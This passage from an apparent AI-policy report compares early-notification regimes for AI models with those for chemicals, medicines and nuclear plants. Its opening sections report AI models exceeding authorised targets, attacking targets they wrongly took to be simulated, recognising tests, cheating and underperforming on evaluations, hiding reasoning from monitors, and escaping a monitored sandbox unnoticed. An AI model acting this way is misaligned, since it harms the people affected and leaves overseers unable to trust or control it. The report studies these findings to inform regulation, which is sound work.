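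It is also hard to tell whether a newer model is safer or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The same doubt applies to a test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

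A developer might dismiss bad behaviour in a test by arguing that the model knew the test wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July exercise and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems the right rule for an authority too, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its reasons.

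Models can also hide an ability or appear to have one they lack. AISI found that models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but had no evidence of models doing so unprompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A model that cheats by getting hold of the answer can pass a test without showing that it can solve the problem. In one case, a setup error had made a cyber task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its count of detected cheating as a minimum.

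### Less informative reasoning

Testers have been able to check for some of these problems by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works through a task. It can reveal a plan to cheat or a suspicion that the task is a test. This written reasoning is one of the main sources of monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

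Monitoring AI systems is getting harder, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that help monitors were weakening faster than the team had expected.

Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, outside researchers tested a wider range of tasks after Astra's release and estimated that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. They had predicted from data up to April 2026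 that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful,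 especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest models of the time, but the company's later documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a decrease in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

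An authority that tests only finished models will therefore find it harder to judge how they will behave, even if it can still measure what they can do. Records from training and internal use become more valuable because they show the model doing real work over weeks. The most concerning behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview was discovered during training and internal use.

### From capability to impact

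Even a perfect test of capability would leave much of a model's impact unknown. For deliberate misuse, a simple formula separates the parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success × average damage

Before release, testers can try to break a model's safeguards and estimate the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds under test conditions. The number of attempts after release and the damage they cause depend on the model's users and their targets.

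A more capable model can do less harm, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show. Astra solved 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol, but it complied with only 8.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 41 per cent for Sol. If these test results held in real use, which is unlikely, the expected harm from an attacker who tries once would be about half as great with Astra as with Sol (2.5 × 8.5 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.52).

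Astra's advantage disappears if attackers persist. If each try is independent, an attacker needs five tries for a 93 per cent chance of getting past Sol's safeguards and 30 tries for the same chance with Astra. Thirty tries are not many for a determined criminal, who would then have the more capable model. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which may stop some attackers before the thirtieth try, but nobody can measure how well this works until real criminals start using the model.

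Some of a model's effects have therefore been measured only after people outside the company began to use it, including how OpenAI's agents behaved in customers' work and how many software flaws Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview. Evidence of criminal use also comes from real incidents. *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems* (Kohler, 2026) describes an FBI warning about AI agents that can find routes through an organisation's accounts and permissions within hours. Kohler works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding and closing such routes.

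Even after an attack, it can be unclear how much AI contributed. In an intrusion that became public in October 2026, an unidentified group entered a company's network through flaws in its remote-login software. The researchers who caught the group had only medium confidence that it had used AI tools to help write its attack code, according to Focused Hunts' *Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day Chain Enables Unauthenticated Root Access* (2026). It is harder still to establish which developer's model an attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

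The break-in at Hugging Face and the fake accounts in AISI's exercise, by contrast, happened during tests. An authority that wants to limit such accidents has to know about a model before anyone tests it with dangerous tools or internet access. If it also wants to measure the model's effects on society, it needs reports for as long as people use the model.

| Stage | What can be assessed | How reliably | What can still be changed |
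|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Training compute, likely general capability | Well for compute, roughly for general capability, poorly for specific dangers | Almost everything |
| During training | Abilities of snapshots, unexpected behaviour | High scores are a useful warning; low scores soon go out of date | Rest of the training, security, safeguards, release plans |
| Internal use before release | Behaviour in real work over weeks | Better than short tests for rare behaviour, if the developer monitors and reports it | Post-training, staff access, safeguards, release plans |
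| Finished model before release | Specific abilities, resistance to known ways round the safeguards | Well as a minimum for ability; poorly for rare behaviour or if the model recognises the test | Safeguards, release date, who gets access; retraining is slow and costly |
| Limited access | Partners' results, repeated official tests | Fairly well for partners' uses, poorly for misuse by the public | Safeguards, who gets access next, preparation of defences |
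| After public release | Actual use, misuse and damage | Best for real behaviour, but often uncertain about one model's share of the harm | Safeguards and access if the developer hosts the model; only society's defences if the weights are public |

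## What other industries' records show about early notification

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and nuclear plants have also had to choose between early and late notification, and their records show what happened to many projects after filing. McKernon and colleagues cite registers in all three sectors as precedents for their AI registry. The chemical records allow the closest comparison, because the United States and the EU regulated the same kind of product but asked for notice at different times.

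### Chemicals: notice before manufacture or at marketing

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture or import a new chemical. The notice identifies the chemical and describes how the company will make it, in what quantity and for what uses. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the company must include any test results it has but need not carry out tests. Under the EU's earlier system, which a new law began to replace in 2007, companies had to notify a national authority once they marketed 10 kilograms of a new chemical, and had to supply more test data as the amount grew, according to GAO's comparison of the two systems.

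About half of the chemicals that companies notify to American regulators go into production. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* (2018), an article by a law firm that specialises in chemical regulation, tracked the notices filed in two fiscal years. By May 2018, companies had begun to make 359 of the 764 chemicals notified in 2014 (47 per cent) and 336 of the 669 notified in 2015 (50 per cent). The share was similar in the programme's first years. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notice Questions and Answers* (1983), the review period had ended for 1,878 notices by March 1983, and 777 of those chemicals (41 per cent) were in commercial production.

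The share for a single year's notices is a better guide than totals for longer periods, which are hard to reconcile. GAO reported that companies had gone on to make about 20,000 of more than 40,000 chemicals reviewed by 2005, but EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* gives only 14,206 reports of manufacture from 1979 to 2016.

The law firm found a much lower rate, 21 per cent, for notices filed in fiscal 2017, and blamed a 2016 reform that made reviews stricter. Companies often take a year or two to start production, and some of these had had only eight months, so the figure exaggerates the fall.

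A company that has notified EPA of a new chemical must send a second, short notice when manufacture begins, because its intentions may change after it files the first, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 5 Premanufacture Review of New Chemical Substances*. If the company abandons the chemical, it sends nothing and the chemical stays off the official inventory, so EPA learns which chemicals have been dropped mostly from the lack of a second notice. Based on EPA's estimates, the first notice takes about 250 hours of work and the second takes 17. An AI authority could copy this arrangement by treating a planned model as active only once the developer confirms that training has begun. It would still need some way to catch developers that start training without reporting it. EPA inspects companies' records to catch unreported manufacture.

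### What assessors could learn from thin filings

Most American notices give EPA little evidence of whether a chemical is dangerous. Between 1979 and 1985, 54 per cent contained no test data, according to EPA's *The Premanufacture Notification (PMN) Review Process*, a manual from the 1990s. Only 38 per cent included a test of whether a single dose is poisonous when swallowed, and only 6 per cent included a test of how the chemical breaks down in the environment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* found that even for chemicals meant for consumer products, more than half of the notices contained no toxicity data. By 2005, EPA estimated that about 15 per cent of all notices included health or safety tests.

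Companies have good reasons not to test chemicals before filing. GAO noted that tests can take over a year and that some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a company makes only half of the chemicals it notifies regulators about, early testing would waste much of that money.

EPA fills the gap with predictions, which its scientists make by comparing a new chemical with already tested chemicals of similar molecular structure. European companies had to submit real test results, so EPA and the European Commission could check the predictions against them. Their joint study (EPA 1993) examined the predicted acute toxicity of 142 new chemicals. More than 80 per cent had low toxicity, and EPA's methods identified them correctly. But about 12 per cent had an appreciable level of toxicity that the methods had missed. The remaining chemicals made up less than 8 per cent. Even if all of these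 were toxic and correctly identified, the methods missed at least three in five of the toxic chemicals.

The method was right about most chemicals because most are not very poisonous, so its overall accuracy would have misled an authority that looked at nothing else. The study concluded that assessors need test data where acute toxicity matters. Predictions of physical properties also varied in quality. For vapour pressure, which affects how readily a chemical gets into the air, EPA (1993) found that predictions came within a factor of ten of the measured value for 71 of 113 chemicals. Forecasts of AI capabilities are likewise least reliable for the specific dangers that an authority most wants to know about.

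EPA used its predictions mainly to decide which submissions to examine more closely. According to the manual, staff dropped about 80 per cent of cases from review within 19 days and gave about 5 per cent a detailed study. This sorting let the agency handle some 2,500 submissions a year, but staff could easily drop a toxic chemical that the predictions had missed.

### Whether early notice led to early action

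Even with so little data, EPA acted on some notices before anyone made the chemical. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Actions Taken by the Environmental Protection Agency* counted 66 actions on roughly the first 1,500 notices, or 4.4 per cent. Most were informal. In one case a company tested its chemical at EPA's request, found that it caused mutations in bacteria, and agreed to put warning labels on the containers. Companies gave up nine chemicals after EPA formally demanded more tests, including six from a family newly suspected of causing cancer. Industry reviewers said the cost of the tests could explain these withdrawals, so the withdrawals do not prove that the chemicals were dangerous.

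By 2005 EPA had taken some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 chemicals, or about 11 per cent. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after learning that EPA planned restrictions. EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 other chemicals. GAO still judged that the reviews gave only limited assurance of finding the risks before a chemical went on sale.

The reform of 2016 left the 90-day notice in place but changed what EPA had to do with it. Previously the agency could let a chemical through by taking no action. Now it must reach a formal decision on the risk of every one. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows the results of 2,357 completed reviews up to November 2025:

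| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 790 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,055 | 45% |
| Not allowed, or not until the company supplies more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 489 | 21% |

EPA now restricts almost half of the chemicals it reviews, although companies file at the same point as before. So how often an early notice leads to action depends heavily on what the law requires the regulator to do after receiving it.

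The stricter duty also created a backlog. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the agency had 446 notices under review, about three years' work at the previous fiscal year's pace, although 144 of them were waiting for the companies to reply or sign an order.

### Changes and secrets after filing

A company does not have to correct its notice if it later makes more of the chemical or sells it for other purposes. GAO noted in an earlier review, with data up to 1983, that once EPA had finished with a chemical, anyone could make it in any quantity and for any use without further notice. EPA can issue a rule that requires a new notice before a significant new use, but by 2005 it had done so for only a small share of new chemicals. The European system handled growth better because rising sales triggered further tests.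 An AI law could likewise require an update when a developer gives a model to many more users.

American companies claim some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of their notices to EPA. Each month EPA publishes a summary of the notices, using generic names for chemicals whose exact identity is secret. It keeps the exact names in a confidential part of the inventory. A company can ask whether its chemical is already listed there only if it shows that it intends to make the chemical, which stops companies from asking just to learn about their competitors' chemicals.

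This protection has drawbacks. In 2005 EPA could not share the confidential material with state regulators or foreign governments, even to improve its prediction methods, and it lacked the staff to challenge many of the companies' claims. EDF, an environmental campaign group, later complained that EPA was also failing to publish notices that the law required it to make public. An AI authority that expects to work with its counterparts abroad would need the power to share notices from the start. Canada's chemicals law allows such sharing if the other government agrees to keep the information secret.

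### Medicines: filing before human trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. If the trials go well, the company applies years later for approval to sell the drug.

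Most drugs in the early filings never reach patients outside a trial. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), published by the industry association Biotechnology Innovation Organization and its partners, estimated from 2011 to 2020 results that 7.9 per cent of drug programmes entering human trials win approval. Once a company applies for approval, the chance is 90.6 per cent. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) used a different method and estimated that 13.8 per cent of drugs entering trials win approval.

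Nine in ten drugs fail after the early filing, so the filing is a poor guide to which drugs will reach the market. The FDA still needs it for every drug, because a trial can harm participants whether or not the company ever sells the drug. The same reasoning applies to AI models that a company trains and uses but never releases.

Early review does not catch every danger. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered multiple organ failure within hours of receiving a drug called TGN1412. The British regulator had authorised the trial, and monkeys had tolerated far larger doses. The volunteers had received the drug within minutes of one another, so nobody had time to see how the first one reacted. Because predictions from animal tests can be badly wrong, European guidance afterwards relied on a cautious first exposure as well as better prediction. It advised companies to leave time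 between the first participants.

The FDA, unlike the EU's AI Office, has clear procedures for abandoned projects. A company can withdraw its application at any time, but if it withdraws for safety reasons, it must warn the doctors and ethics boards involved. If no one enters a trial for two years, the FDA can declare the application inactive and, after five more years, close the file.

The FDA also keeps early filings secret and will not confirm that an application exists unless the company has already disclosed it. Public registers of clinical trials serve a different purpose. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first participant. American law requires most trials after the first phase to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and generally requires results to be reported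 within a year of completion.

Before these rules, a company could run a trial, dislike the result and leave no public record of the trial. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues used FDA files to find out how often this happened. The FDA had records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Anyone reading only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent positive.

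Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies had told the FDA about them before anyone knew the results. An AI authority could keep a list of planned models up to date using methods from the main American trial register. The register lists trials that stopped before anyone enrolled separately from those that stopped later, and has a field for the reason. If a trial is past its expected end and nobody has updated the entry for two years, the register marks its status as unknown.

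Registration works less well when nobody enforces the reporting that should follow. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due under American law. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 36 per cent had not reported at all.

### Nuclear plants: from 180 days before fuel to the decision to build

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to make sure that countries do not divert material to weapons. Under its standard arrangements from 1976, a country normally had until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived to supply design information for a new plant, and by then the plant could be almost finished.

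After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly built plants for a nuclear weapons programme. The following year, the IAEA's governing board changed its rule on when countries must report new nuclear plants. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a country to supply preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and to add detail as the design develops. Inspectors can then compare the building with the drawings while the pipes are still visible, and plan where to put cameras and seals, but they cannot forbid construction.

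Iran accepted the newer rule in February 2003, after an exile group had revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran said it was suspending the rule and returning to the 180-day version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone and that Iran's agreement had no procedure for suspending it.

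On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that the plant was at Fordow, under a mountain near Qom. Iran said that it had decided to build there in the second half of 2007, after the suspension, and that only the older rule therefore applied. The IAEA had information that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the newer rule.

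Fordow began enriching uranium in December 2011. Under the 180-day rule, Iran would have had to report the plant by about June 2011. The newer rule would have required a report in 2007, nearly four years earlier, even by Iran's own account of when it decided to build the plant. Inspectors first visited in October 2009, more than two years before any uranium arrived, but because of Iran's letter and foreign intelligence, not because Iran had complied with the rule.

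The early trigger still mattered because it made secret construction a breach in itself. Under the older rule, a country could hide a half-built plant without breaking its duty to report. The newer rule allowed the IAEA to object to Fordow while it was still an empty building. A duty to notify at the planning stage would have the same effect in AI. An authority that discovered a large undeclared training run could show that the developer had broken the law without waiting for a release.

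In this case, Iran supplied the date of its own decision, and outsiders needed intelligence to dispute it. The EU's AI rule has the same weakness.

The dispute continued long after 2009. Iran agreed to apply the newer rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA objected again. Iran also announced in late 2009 that it would build ten more enrichment plants. Those plans may never have existed, and the IAEA asked for details for years without getting a substantive answer. When a country closes a plant, the IAEA can keep inspecting it until inspectors confirm that the essential equipment is gone or no longer works. An AI authority could similarly ask a developer to confirm that it had deleted a cancelled model's weights.

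If a country asks, the IAEA must be prepared to examine its most sensitive design drawings on the country's own premises, provided the drawings remain available for later checks. Officials could likewise read a detailed training plan at the developer's office, so that the authority would have no copy to leak.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The sectors differ from AI in ways that affect how much their figures can tell an AI regulator.

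| Sector | What exists at the first filing | Usual time from filing to normal use | Possible harm before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals in the US | The chemical, in small quantities | Up to about two years | Mainly to people who handle it |
| Medicines | The drug, with animal results | About ten years | To trial participants |
| Nuclear plants | A decision to build and an early design | Several years | Secret preparation for weapons |
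| General-purpose models, at planning | A compute budget and results from small models | Often less than a year | Theft of weights, accidents in testing or internal use |

The most important difference is probably that a chemical's toxicity does not change after a company notifies EPA of it, so every later test adds to what is known about the same substance. The same is true of a drug, even if the company changes the dose or tries it on another disease. An AI developer at the planning stage does not yet have the product. The American chemical notice is therefore more like notice of a finished model shortly before release. The IAEA's newer rule is the closest parallel to planning-stage notice, but the builder of an enrichment plant, unlike an AI developer, knows quite well what the finished plant will be able to do.

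Fifty per cent of notified chemicals go into production and 8 per cent of drugs win approval, but neither figure can serve as an estimate for AI models. Drugs fail mostly because late-stage trials show that they don't work or aren't safe, and AI training has no close equivalent to that stage. The fee for a standard chemical notice is $37,000, so a company can afford to file for products it may never make. A developer that has set aside $70 million of computing for one training run has stronger reasons to finish it, though it may still decide to keep the model for internal use.

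AI development also moves too fast for the other sectors' timetables. If a developer filed 30 days before a 90-day training run, a review as long as EPA's 90-day chemical review would end two-thirds of the way through training. An AI authority could finish such a review before training began only if developers filed much earlier or had to wait to start.

EPA could compare a new chemical with thousands of earlier ones, whereas an AI authority will have only a few dozen comparable models, most of them already out of date. Fewer notices are easier to handle, but EPA's experience suggests that even a small number can cause delays. The agency received only 175 notices in fiscal 2025 and still had a backlog. An AI authority that had to reach a formal decision on each of about 100 planning notices a year could fall behind too.

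Chemical law is the weakest guide to risks before release. It exempts small quantities that a company makes only for research, which is reasonable when trained staff can keep a substance in a laboratory. A similar rule for AI would have exempted the OpenAI research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Medicine offers a better rule, because a company must file before first giving a drug to a person, however unlikely the drug is to reach the market. The equivalent for an AI model would be to notify regulators before staff first connect it to real systems or test it with dangerous tools, which can happen during training.
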